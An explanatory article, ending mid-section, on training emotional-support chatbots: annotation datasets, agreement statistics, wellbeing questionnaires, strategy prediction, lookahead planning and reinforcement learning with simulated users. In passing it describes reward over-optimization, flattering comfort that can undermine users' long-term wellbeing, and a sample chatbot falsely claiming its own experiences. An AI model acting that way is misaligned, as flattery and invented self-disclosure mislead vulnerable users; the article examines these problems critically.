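# Training dialogue systems on emotional data to promote user wellbeing: evidence and evaluation

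## What emotional data and user wellbeing mean

Emotional data are conversations, recordings or ratings that contain information about what people feel or how others respond to those feelings. Researchers and companies use such data to train chatbots, most of which now run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting it one fragment at a time. Developers want the chatbots to answer people in distress with more tact and warmth, and many cite user wellbeing as the reason. In the Columbia University doctoral thesis *Modeling Empathy and Human Conversation Dynamics*, Chen (2026) calls empathetic communication essential for human wellbeing and presents 106,000 synthetic empathetic dialogues for training models.

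Suppose a woman tells a volunteer on a support forum that she has lost her job and feels worthless. The volunteer replies that losing work without warning would shake anyone, and asks what the job had meant to her. A research team collects the conversation. One annotator labels her message "sadness" and labels the reply with two support strategies, which describe what a supporter does in a turn. In this case, the strategies are reflecting a feeling and asking a question. A second annotator rates how empathic the reply seems on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers then turn these labels and ratings into a training signal, perhaps by keeping only the conversations rated 4 or 5 as examples for a model to imitate. Some months later, the finished chatbot gives a similar reply to a man who has also lost his job. He may or may not feel better that evening, and by spring he may have found work or stopped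 looking.

Each step needs its own evidence, because any one can fail while the others hold. The annotator saw only text, and the woman may have felt more anger than sadness. The volunteer's reply may have received its rating because it was long. The model may learn a stock phrase of sympathy and put it before every answer, even when someone asks for the address of the benefits office. A reply that any reader would call empathic may leave the man's situation unchanged. Chen scored a fine-tuned model with an automatic empathy measure and had people choose between pairs of replies. Both methods evaluate the replies. How recipients feel an hour later, or live three months later, has to be measured separately.

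### Agreement between annotators

At the label, the usual evidence is agreement. A team has two or more people label the same messages and counts how often they coincide. The raw percentage can flatter them, though. If nearly every reply in a collection is supportive, two annotators who tick "supportive" without reading a word will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

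kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each ticked "yes" as often as they actually did, but for items chosen at random. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

An invented example shows how much kappa corrects for chance agreement. Two annotators read 100 replies and decide whether each one validates the user's feeling. Both answer yes for 80 replies and both answer no for 5, so observed agreement is 0.85. Only the first annotator answers yes for 5 replies, and only the second for 10, which gives the first 85 yes answers in total and the second 90. By chance, they would both answer yes at a rate of 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 and both answer no at a rate of 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, for a chance agreement of 0.78.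 Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. If both annotators had split their answers evenly between yes and no, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

Statisticians still disagree about how to interpret intermediate values of kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, and no threshold guarantees that a label is good. Two annotators with the same training can agree perfectly that a woman is sad and both be wrong, since neither asked her how she felt. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient for construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after.

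### How a language model learns from labelled conversations

Before using any emotional data, developers pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting model can supply many facts but is bad at conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Given the woman's message, such a model might well continue her forum post instead of answering it.

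Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the examples now have the form the developers want, such as a message followed by a good reply. This is the simplest way to use the volunteer's conversation, and it makes replies like the one in that conversation more probable. The examples don't show which of two possible replies would have been better, so the model learns to produce whatever they contain, including their clichés.

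In preference training, people read two or more replies to the same message and say which they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each reply a single score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, combined written demonstrations with rankings of this kind. Human evaluators preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. One of Lambert's examples of what preferences can change involves a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells him he will be fine and should stop overthinking it, while a warmer one calls the stress normal and suggests one quick practice run and then rest. Much of the difference is style, which raters can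 easily choose between even though it is hard to specify in a rule.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted to make high-reward replies more likely. The reward can come from a reward model, from a grade against written criteria or, in mathematics, from a check that the answer is correct. No such check exists for consoling somebody. Lambert describes the preference signal as at best a proxy for the real objective, which makes the process prone to over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. Developers therefore constrain the training, for instance by penalizing the model for drifting too far from its starting point. This limits the damage from a poor proxy but does not make the proxy match the real objective.

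### Four senses of wellbeing

What they say they want is wellbeing, and psychologists use that word for at least four different things, each with its own questionnaires.

Momentary mood is how a person feels during or just after a conversation. A standard instrument for measuring it is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), introduced in *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect* (Watson, Clark and Tellegen, 1988). Respondents rate 20 mood words, ten pleasant ("enthusiastic", "alert") and ten unpleasant ("ashamed", "jittery"), on a five-point scale for how much they have felt each over a given period. Researchers choose the period, and Watson and colleagues tested seven, from "right now" to "in general". A PANAS score is hard to interpret unless the study reports which period it used.

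Two of their findings matter for anyone who tests a chatbot with the questionnaire. First, positive and negative affect were nearly independent, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.23, so a conversation can calm users without making them more interested in their day. Second, mood "right now" was fairly stable. When 101 students filled in the questionnaire again eight weeks later, their two momentary ratings correlated at 0.54 for positive affect and 0.45 for negative affect. Because part of any mood score reflects the person's usual level, researchers need readings from both before and after a conversation to measure its effect, and preferably a comparison group.

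Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life as a whole. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, by Ed Diener and colleagues, measures it with five statements, such as "In most ways, my life is close to my ideal". Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35 (Harvard School of Public Health). The scale takes about a minute to complete (University of Illinois, *Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*). Its statements refer to no particular period (Carnegie Mellon University, *Life Satisfaction*), which suits a judgement about life as a whole but makes the scale unlikely to detect the effect of a single conversation.

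Flourishing is a broader concept, which Butler and Kern (2016), in *The PERMA-Profiler*, define as a dynamic state of functioning well across several psychological and social domains. They measure the five domains that the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Three questions cover each domain, and eight more cover overall wellbeing, negative emotion, loneliness and physical health. Respondents answer all 23 on a scale from 0 to 10. The questions are about life in general, and two quoted by EdTech Books ask how often respondents feel joyful and how often they lose track of time while doing something they enjoy. Butler and Kern report the results as a profile across the domains, which can show differences that an average would hide. For example, a man who talks to a chatbot every night might score higher on positive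 emotion and lower on relationships. They also say that no single model of wellbeing is best, so a developer who chooses an instrument is partly deciding what wellbeing will mean for the product.

In the fourth, clinical sense, wellbeing means the absence of symptoms. The PHQ-9 questionnaire covers the nine diagnostic criteria for depression, including low mood, loss of interest and thoughts of self-harm. Patients rate how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals run from 0 to 27, with mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression starting at 5, 10, 15 and 20. In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) compared the scores of 580 primary-care patients with diagnoses from an independent interview. A cut-off of 10 correctly classified 88 percent of the patients with major depression and 88 percent of those without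 it. But of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more, only 36 had major depression; 34 had a lesser depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder. A score of 10 or more is a reason to assess the patient further, and PHQ-9 scores alone can't establish how many users in a trial "moved out of depression".

Because the PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, someone who fills it in the day after first talking to a chatbot is mostly describing the thirteen days before that conversation.

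These senses overlap but are not the same. Psychologists who study wellbeing mostly hold, as Butler and Kern put it, that a lack of loneliness or depression is not the same as the presence of connection or happiness. *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Psychological Correlates in College Students* cites a correlation of −0.65 between PHQ-9 depression scores and psychological wellbeing, which is consistent with this view because it means each measure accounts for only about 42% of the variation in the other. A team can therefore find that its chatbot reduced symptoms and still not know whether its users are living well.

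### When comfort and wellbeing part

Training on emotional data is difficult because a reply that improves someone's mood may not improve their wellbeing in the longer-lasting senses. Two months after losing her job, the woman in the earlier example might tell a chatbot that she has stopped applying because every rejection makes her feel sick, and that she would rather live on her retirement savings until something turns up. One reply tells her that she has been through enough, that she knows herself best and that rest is never wasted. Another agrees that the rejections must hurt, then asks how many months her savings would last, points out that a long gap may make the next application harder, and suggests sending one this week with a friend beside her. She would probably score better on the PANAS that evening after the first reply. But a year later she could easily score higher on the Satisfaction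 with Life Scale after the second, if it had led to a job and the first had left her with no savings.

An uncomfortable reply is not necessarily a good one, because it can hurt without helping anyone. Comfort may have been exactly what she needed on the night she was dismissed, but the same words can be helpful at one time and harmful two months later.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, base their definition of wellbeing on this gap. They define it as the extent to which an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over a longer period, as opposed to how the person feels at the time. They point out that athletes in the gym accept pain for the sake of something they value, and that smokers enjoy a habit they may despise. Their conversational example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. Answering that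 the other person is probably just busy is kind and may be true on any one evening, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. A rater who compares single replies has no reason to mark any of these answers down.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that developers should offer a mode that they train and test for long-term outcomes. This proposal has its own difficulties, but their point about the labels holds regardless. When a rater picks the comforting reply to the woman with the retirement savings, the data record only that one person, reading one exchange, preferred that reply. The rater will not learn whether she found work, and the developers will not either unless someone asks her later.

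## What annotators label in emotional conversations

A preference between two replies is about the least detailed label a rater can give, and most public collections of emotional conversations contain more specific ones. Some annotators name what the person seeking support feels, some grade the empathy in the reply, some name the technique the reply uses, and some judge emotion from a face or voice. The same label can mean different things across these collections. "Sadness" may be a word somebody picked from a menu before writing anything, a feeling a person reported in a survey, or a student's opinion of an actor on television.

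### The speaker's emotion

Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, presented EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 24,850 short conversations, each labeled with one of 32 emotions. They hired 810 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker picked an emotion word and described, in one to three sentences, a situation in which they had felt that way. The worker then told another worker about the situation in a chat. This listener saw neither the label nor the description. In one conversation labeled "afraid", the speaker mentions strange noises around the house at night, and the listener calls that scary and asks what the noises might be.

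The label therefore comes before the conversation. Nobody had to read the chat afterwards and judge what the speaker felt, so there are no paired judgments from which to calculate kappa. One advantage is that the label is the speaker's own word rather than a stranger's guess. But it describes a remembered occasion, and the speaker didn't have a free choice of words. To keep the collection balanced, Rashkin and colleagues soon began to offer newcomers only the three emotions with the fewest conversations so far. In the training portion, "surprised" accounts for 5.1 percent of conversations, "faithful" for 1.9 percent and most of the others for about 3 percent. This balancing gives a model examples of rare emotions to learn from, but the collection can't show how often people bring up each emotion.

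Several labels are near-synonyms, such as "afraid" and "terrified", so a classifier that confuses them is marked wrong for a mistake few listeners would notice. Each conversation also has only one label, although someone who has just lost their job may well be devastated, ashamed and afraid in the same message.

The listener's messages have no label. According to *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (2020), the workers were told to show empathy when they replied, and almost all of the dialogues are empathetic. The dialogues average 4.31 messages, which leaves the listener about two turns. In both the "sad" and the "devastated" conversations, the listeners' three most-used content words are "sorry", "oh" and "hear". A model that imitates these listeners therefore learns how paid strangers express sympathy in short exchanges. A small group of workers wrote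 much of the material, since the median worker took part in 8 conversations and the average worker in 61.

### Empathy in the reply

Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) introduced EPITOME, a scheme for grading replies, in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. Annotators read a single reply together with the post it answers and grade each of three empathy mechanisms as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2), for a total between 0 and 6. All the examples below answer a person who is about to have an anxiety attack.

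| Mechanism | What the supporter does | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Communicates an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks about feelings or experiences that the post leaves out | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

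Eight crowdworkers graded empathy in 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, 7,062 of them from the peer-support network TalkLife and the rest from mental-health forums on Reddit. They also highlighted the words that justified each grade. Each worker had 30 to 60 minutes of training by phone and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. Agreement between pairs of workers averaged a kappa of 0.69, compared with about 0.60 in earlier studies of empathy in face-to-face therapy.

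The workers rarely used some grades. They found a strong emotional reaction in 609 replies, or 6 percent. They gave the middle grade for interpretations to 293, or 3 percent, so the three-point interpretations scale was in practice close to a yes-or-no question.

Replies that contain only advice or facts score zero on all three mechanisms, which Sharma and colleagues say is consistent with existing empathy scales. If a volunteer told the woman who lost her job that her claim for benefits must arrive by Friday, the reply would get 0 out of 6, even if it was the most useful message she received that week. Whether advice scores can depend heavily on its phrasing. In a small demonstration, three people rewrote replies with automatic feedback based on EPITOME. One original reply recommended meditation. The rewritten version gave much the same advice as a question, asking whether the person had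 considered trying meditation, and Sharma and colleagues cite that question as an exploration.

The grades also seem to depend mainly on the wording of the reply, even though annotators are told to judge it in context. Sharma and colleagues trained a model to predict the grades, then retrained it without the posts. Accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points for every mechanism, although a stricter measure that weights the three grades equally fell by as much as 8 points. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025), which uses the same labels, cites a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues in which models tended to ignore what the first speaker had said. An automatic grader could therefore give full marks to "This must be terrifying" as a reply to someone who is mostly relieved.

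EPITOME measures the empathy expressed in a reply, which may differ from the empathy the person who wrote the post perceives. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this, but they relied on trained outside annotators because asking people in distress to rate replies is difficult and ethically risky.

### The supporter's strategy

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) reasoned that a good supporter does more than express empathy, and that a single reply leaves little room for the rest. For *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, they therefore built ESConv, a collection of conversations that average about 30 messages. Each supporter message is labeled with its support strategy.

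The framework comes from psychologist Clara Hill's helping skills theory, which divides a helping conversation into exploration, insight and action. In the insight stage, the helper offers a new interpretation of the other person's behaviour and feelings. Liu and colleagues thought this too difficult and risky for inexperienced supporters, and replaced it with a stage they call comforting. They also left out "challenging", the skill of pointing out contradictions or irrational beliefs that the person doesn't see. Both decisions are sensible for amateurs, but they leave annotators without a label for telling the woman with the retirement savings that her plan will probably fail.

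Seven strategies remain:

- Question: asking about the problem.
- Restatement or Paraphrasing: putting the person's account more concisely.
- Reflection of Feelings: describing what the person feels.
- Self-disclosure: sharing a similar experience or emotion.
- Affirmation and Reassurance: affirming the person's strengths and encouraging them.
- Providing Suggestions: proposing a change without telling the person what to do.
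- Information: offering facts, opinions or resources.

An eighth label, Others, covers pleasantries and anything else that doesn't fit. Questions are the most common strategy, at 20.9 percent of the supporters' messages, and restatements are the least common, at 5.9 percent.

Supporters had to pass a tutorial written by Liu and colleagues. It had eleven tasks, one for each stage and each label, and each task paired a conversation excerpt with a quiz question. Of 5,449 applicants, 425 passed. The help-seekers were also paid crowdworkers. Before each chat, they chose one of five problems and one of seven emotions, rated the emotion's intensity from 1 to 5 and described the situation. About three quarters of the conversations concerned a current problem, and the rest concerned an earlier one. During the chat, the supporter chose a strategy and then wrote a message to carry it out, so the label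 records what the supporter intended to do.

Liu and colleagues collected 2,472 conversations and discarded those that the help-seeker had left unfinished or that had fewer than 16 messages, which left 1,342. Of these, 1,053 passed an automatic check based on message length, the help-seeker's ratings of the supporter's understanding and relevance, and whether the help-seeker's emotion had become less intense. The version that researchers now download is larger, with 1,300 conversations.

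To set the thresholds of their rule for which conversations to keep, Liu and colleagues compared its results with the judgments of three trained annotators on 100 conversations. The average kappa between the rule and the annotators was 0.576. They give no kappa for the strategy labels. Instead, they asked newly qualified supporters to review 2,545 messages, about 17 percent of the total. The researchers re-examined a label only if more than three quarters of the reviewers disagreed with it, and changed 139 labels.

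The filter removes most of the conversations that went badly, so ESConv contains many examples of strategies that preceded an improvement and few that preceded a failure. A model trained on it has little data for learning when reassurance fails.

### Faults in the strategy labels

Other researchers soon found problems when they tried to predict the labels. In *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) reported that Providing Suggestions and Information are often hard to tell apart, and they merged the two categories. One message labeled Information tells the help-seeker to think about the pros and cons of staying in a job, which is plainly a suggestion. Another, labeled Providing Suggestions, proposes a debt relief program but also gives information by explaining that such programs can reduce debts substantially.

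Cheng and colleagues also re-examined the Others category. About half of its messages were pleasantries, which they moved to a new category called Greetings because they considered a friendly opening a strategy too. Many of the remaining messages should have been labelled with one of the named strategies. They treated everything left in Others as unlabelled and excluded it when training their strategy planner. Others is the second-largest category in the original statistics, with 18.1 percent of supporter messages, so this is a considerable amount of noise.

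One label is doubtful even in the sample conversation that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate the scheme. A student whose school has closed is worried about final exams, and the supporter replies that they can see how that would be frustrating. This reply is labeled Restatement or Paraphrasing, but it names a feeling, so it fits the definition of Reflection of Feelings at least as well.

Even if every label were correct, a supporter's next strategy would be hard to predict. Wan, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *EmoDynamiX*, built a system to predict it from the five preceding messages. The system scored 27.7 out of 100 on ESConv in macro F1, which measures how reliably a model identifies each strategy and counts rare strategies as much as common ones. Every system they compared it with scored lower, including GPT-3.5 at 18.1. Its score was about the same, 27.9, on AnnoMI, a collection of 133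 counselling dialogues annotated by experts, though so small a collection also gives a model little to learn from.

Stronger models would probably do better. But a perfect score may not be possible or even desirable because, as Wan and colleagues concede, other strategies might have worked just as well as the recorded one. After the woman writes that she feels worthless, a supporter could reasonably ask a question, reflect her feeling or reassure her. The collection contains only the strategy one supporter chose, and a model that picks another gets no credit.

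### Voices and faces

Text leaves out much of what a listener would notice, such as a flat voice or a smile that doesn't fit the words. Chu, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multimodal Emotional Support Conversation Systems*, tried to include these signals. Their dataset, MESC, contains 1,019 dialogues (28,762 utterances) from the television drama *In Treatment*, which follows a psychotherapist and his patients. Each utterance is labeled with one of seven emotions, and the therapist's utterances are also labeled with one of ten strategies, including interpretation, the kind of move ESConv avoids.

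GPT-3.5 produced the first set of labels, but only about 25 percent were right. Graduate students who specialized in emotional support then watched the clips and corrected the labels. Two students worked on each item, and a third settled disagreements. They revised over 70 percent of the emotion labels and over 83 percent of the strategy labels. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two raters, was 0.57 for emotions and 0.69 for strategies. Because the students started from the same machine-made labels, some of that agreement may come from leaving the same labels unchanged.

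Annotators agreed more about what the therapist was doing than about what anyone was feeling, even though they could see the speakers' faces and hear their voices. They were also watching well-trained actors convey emotions that a scriptwriter had assigned. Such performances are probably clearer than the behaviour of a real patient who is trying not to cry.

Hume AI, a company founded by the psychologist Alan Cowen, uses continuous scores instead of a single category. Its approach, semantic space theory, treats emotions as positions in a space with many dimensions. Researchers ask how many dimensions the space has, which concepts describe them best, and whether emotions form separate clusters or shade into one another. *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), by Cowen and Dacher Keltner, found 27 varieties of reported emotion in 853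 people's reactions to 2,185 short videos, with gradual transitions between many of them. The same method can describe expressions. A recording of the woman's voice might score 0.6 for sadness, 0.4 for shame and 0.3 for tiredness (the numbers are invented), whereas in EmpatheticDialogues she would have to choose one emotion.

Psychologists disagree about how far an expression reveals a feeling. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on faces and concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that how they express an emotion varies a lot between cultures, situations and even people in the same situation. Similar facial movements can also express more than one emotion. Cowen, Keltner and two colleagues answered in *Mapping the Passions* (2019) that the debate had focused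 too narrowly on six basic emotions and their stereotyped faces, and that a richer set of categories captures far more of what people express.

A richer description of an expression is an improvement on six emotion categories, and scores based on observers' ratings can predict well how other observers would describe a recording. But neither establishes what the person in the recording feels. If a woman has learned to sound cheerful on the phone, a more detailed profile will mostly add detail about her cheerful voice.

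### One exchange under every scheme

The schemes overlap little, as the woman's first exchange with the volunteer shows. The volunteer said that losing work without warning would shake anyone and asked what the job had meant to her. The labels below are plausible examples, not taken from any collection.

| Scheme | Her message | The reply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | "Devastated", which she chose before the chat | No label | Whether the reply was any good |
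| EPITOME | No label, though annotators read it as context | Emotional reactions 0, interpretations 2, explorations 2 | What she felt, and any practical help |
| ESConv | Job crisis; sadness, intensity 5 | Reflection of Feelings, then Question | How well the volunteer carried out each strategy |
| MESC | Sadness, judged from a video | Neutral; interpretation, then open question | What she would say she felt |
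| Continuous scores | A profile of her voice or face | A profile of the volunteer's voice or face | Why she feels that way |

Some of these entries are debatable. "Would shake anyone" names a feeling, as a strong interpretation should, but attributes it to people in general. Sharma and colleagues count it as an error when their model labels "You are not alone" a strong interpretation, because that phrase only makes the situation universal. A second annotator who applied the same reasoning here could give the volunteer a 0 for interpretations, which would lower the total from 4 to 2.

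The table doesn't include the woman's view of the reply. Among these collections, only ESConv includes this kind of feedback, in the form of a star rating that the person seeking support gave after every two messages from the supporter.

### Dialogues written by models

Collections like ESConv are slow to make because people must apply, train, chat, rate and review, so developers have used language models to write the conversations, as Chen did. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (Vimaleswar, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier examples. For AugESC, researchers fine-tuned a model on ESConv and used it to generate a larger collection, but the new dialogues had no strategy labels. ServeForEmo included these labels by dividing the work among three roles. GPT-4o plays a seeker with a particular problem, a LLaMA model acting as the counsellor reads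 the latest message and selects a strategy, and GPT-4o, now acting as the supporter, writes a reply that follows the strategy. ServeForEmo contains 3,743 dialogues with 59,536 messages.

The synthetic conversations in ServeForEmo are more regular than the human ones in ESConv. ServeForEmo has 29,768 messages each from seekers and supporters. In ESConv, seekers wrote 19,989 messages and supporters 18,376, because people send two messages in a row or leave one unanswered. ESConv's dialogues are also nearly twice as long, averaging 29.5 messages compared with 15.9.

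Synthetic data can also include professional knowledge, though not always in the form of counselling. For a support app that runs offline on a phone, Vimaleswar and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 14,582 question-and-answer pairs from eight psychology and mental-health textbooks. They checked the pairs by hand and joined them in groups of ten to make dialogues between a "seeker" and a "supporter". The facts come from a respectable source, but the seeker asks questions as a student would and has no personal problem to discuss.

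An emotion label means something different in a synthetic dialogue, because nobody felt the emotion. Speakers in EmpatheticDialogues described emotions they remembered feeling, and most of the help-seekers in ESConv described a problem they had at the time. When a synthetic dialogue is labelled "sadness", the label describes either an instruction the model followed or the impression its text makes. Readers can check whether the text fits the label, and may agree almost perfectly, but there is no real seeker who might have felt something else, such as anger. High agreement is therefore easier to reach on synthetic data and is weaker evidence about people.

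Strategy labels hold up better when a model writes the conversation. A question can be labeled as a question whoever wrote it, and a model that selects a strategy and then follows it may even label its messages more consistently than a hurried crowdworker. But the conversation no longer shows how the support affects a person. When GPT-4o, playing the seeker, writes that it feels calmer after the supporter's third message, it is continuing a familiar kind of story. A developer who counts this as a success is measuring only how the model tends to end such conversations.

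Self-disclosure, which accounts for 9.4 percent of the supporters' messages in ESConv, differs from the other strategies because it becomes false when a chatbot copies it. A human supporter who writes that they once lost a job too may be telling the truth, and the message may help for that reason, but a chatbot has never lost a job. EPITOME has a similar problem, because one of its examples of a strong interpretation includes "I also have anxiety attacks at times." Wan and colleagues warn that a system can learn self-disclosure from human data and begin to talk about its own loneliness. They recommend using such strategies cautiously and possibly restricting them. A developer who follows that advice has to remove or rewrite almost a tenth of the supporters' messages in ESConv, including some that help-seekers may have found the most comforting.

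## How emotional labels and scores are used in training

The simplest way to train with a strategy label is to make the model predict the label before it writes a reply. Developers can also use help-seekers' ratings to choose the strategy with the best expected effect, or train without human supporters by rewarding the model for raising a simulated user's emotion score. From the first method to the last, training depends less on what a person did and more on a model's prediction of how somebody would feel.

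### Imitating the strategy and the reply

Liu and colleagues added one step to ordinary fine-tuning on ESConv: they put a special token in front of each supporter message to represent its strategy. A model trained this way answers the woman who lost her job in two steps. It predicts a strategy, such as Reflection of Feelings, and then writes a reply to fit. If x is the conversation so far, s the strategy and y the reply:

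P(s, y | x) = P(s | x) × P(y | x, s)

The first term on the right covers the choice of strategy, and the second covers the wording. Developers can therefore inspect or replace the chosen strategy before the model writes its reply.

Liu and colleagues tested the use of strategy labels in 2021 with small versions of two chatbots, DialoGPT and BlenderBot. When BlenderBot was given the strategy that the human supporter had used, it scored 6.31 on BLEU-2, a measure of the words and word pairs a reply shares with the human one. It scored 5.45 when fine-tuned without strategies and 5.35 when it had to predict the strategy itself. The last score is low partly because a reply that uses a different strategy from the human's tends to score poorly on BLEU-2, even if that strategy might have worked just as well.

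They therefore recruited people to chat with pairs of models and choose the one whose emotional support they preferred, with 100 conversations per pair. The strategy-predicting BlenderBot beat the original by 73 to 20 and the version fine-tuned without strategies by 51 to 34; the rest were ties. The win over the version without strategies met only a lenient standard of statistical significance (p < 0.1). That advantage was clearest for comforting the user (54 to 34) and too small to be reliable for useful suggestions (47 to 39). The strategy-predicting model also beat a version that picked strategies at random, in the same proportions as in ESConv, by 56 to 36. This suggests that when a model uses a strategy matters, as well as how often.

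These comparisons used a version of BlenderBot with 90 million parameters. Current models can reflect a feeling or ask a question when prompted, so the results don't show that strategy labels would improve them. But the main weakness of imitation remains. The trained model used each strategy at about the same points in a conversation as human supporters did, and its training didn't distinguish the times when a strategy had helped from the times when it hadn't.

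### Choosing a strategy by its predicted effect

The help-seekers' star ratings contain some of that missing information. Cheng and colleagues used them in MultiESC, a system from 2022 that estimates how the user will respond over the next few turns. They borrowed the idea from A* search, an algorithm that adds the score of a path so far to an estimate of what is still to come. MultiESC scores every candidate strategy s as:

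F(s) = g(s) + λ · h(s)

Here g(s) reflects how likely a human supporter would be to use the strategy at this point, h(s) is the rating MultiESC expects from the user, and λ, which Cheng and colleagues set to 0.7, is the weight of that expectation. To calculate h(s), MultiESC takes three steps:

1. It generates the six most probable sequences of strategies that could follow s.
2. It predicts the rating the user would give after each sequence.
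3. It multiplies each predicted rating by the probability of its sequence and adds the results.

In an invented example, the model gives reassurance a probability of 0.5 and a question a probability of 0.4. If g is the natural logarithm of the probability, reassurance scores −0.69 and the question −0.92, so a pure imitator would reassure. But the question leads to a sequence rated 4.3 with probability 0.6 and to one rated 3.8 with probability 0.4, for an expected rating of 4.1. The expected rating after reassurance is 3.6. The totals are −0.92 + 0.7 × 4.1 = 1.95 for the question and −0.69 + 0.7 × 3.6 = 1.83 for reassurance, so MultiESC asks the question. (Cheng and colleagues print a minus sign in front of the logarithm, which would favour the least likely strategies and is presumably a slip.)

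Lookahead raised the share of strategies that matched the human supporter's from 38.8 to 42.0 percent. It also raised the predicted user rating from 3.36 to 3.85, but this is weak evidence because a predictor of the same kind had helped to choose the strategies. Four graduate students also tested the system by playing the help-seekers from 128 ESConv dialogues. They preferred the version with lookahead in 46 percent of comparisons and the version without it in 32 percent (p < 0.1). Lookahead helped most with identifying the problem and making suggestions. On empathy, the students slightly preferred the version without it, by 39 to 36 percent.

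In one sample conversation, a user writes that friends have been making jokes about their face. Without lookahead, the system offers sympathy and falsely claims to have dealt with a lot of bullies itself. With lookahead, it calls the jokes horrible and asks whether the user has tried talking to the friends about them.

However, MultiESC looks only two rounds ahead, while supporters in ESConv send an average of 14 messages per conversation. Its predictor also had few failures to learn from, since only 4 percent of the ratings in ESConv are one or two stars. The ratings couldn't show whether support that seemed good at the time turned out badly a month later.

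### A simulated user with a hidden intention

With reinforcement learning, a model can learn without human replies to imitate. In *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained a model by having it talk to simulated users and rewarding it according to the users' emotion scores.

The simulated users come from SAGE, a framework for testing chatbots that Zhang, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025). A language model generates a persona with an age, an occupation, hobbies and a way of speaking. It then writes a background story around a hidden intention, such as wanting the listener to agree that the persona is not at fault. The story also specifies which kinds of reply will raise or lower the persona's emotion.

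After each reply from the model in training, the simulator does two things:

1. It analyses what the reply was meant to express, whether it fits the hidden intention and how the persona would feel about it. It then moves the emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, up or down by at most 10 points.
2. It writes the persona's next message to suit the new score, without revealing the hidden intention.

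The persona says thank you and goodbye if the score reaches 100, and ends the conversation if the score is very low. Otherwise the dialogue continues for up to ten turns (eight, according to an appendix). The reward is the final score divided by 100.

Wang and colleagues created 500 scenarios for training and 100 for testing, with eight hidden goals.

| What the simulated user secretly wants | Training scenarios |
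|---|---|
| Agreement that they are not at fault | 66 |
| Guidance towards self-reflection and growth | 66 |
| Critical analysis of the underlying problems | 66 |
| Deep empathy, not just comfort | 64 |
| Attentive listening | 63 |
| Analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that helps with the difficulty | 58 |
| Sincere praise for something they did | 57 |

Exactly half of these users want reflection, analysis or advice, so a high score doesn't simply measure flattery. For a user like the woman with the retirement savings, being asked how many months her savings would last could raise her score if she wanted advice and lower it if she wanted to hear that she had done nothing wrong. The model in training isn't given her hidden goal and has to infer it from what she writes.

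### Rewarding a reply relative to its alternatives

A reward of 0.60 isn't informative on its own, because an easygoing user might have ended at 60 whatever the model wrote. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore compare the reward with an expected value, and the difference is called the advantage. Wang and colleagues tested two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) typically trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, and it limits how far one update can change the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) needs no second network. The model holds several conversations from the same starting point, four in RLVER, and the group's average serves as the expected reward:

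advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

For example, four conversations with the same simulated user might end with scores of 40, 55, 60 and 85, which have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 16.2.

| Final score | Distance from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −20 | −1.23 |
| 55 | −5 | −0.31 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 85 | +25 | +1.54 |

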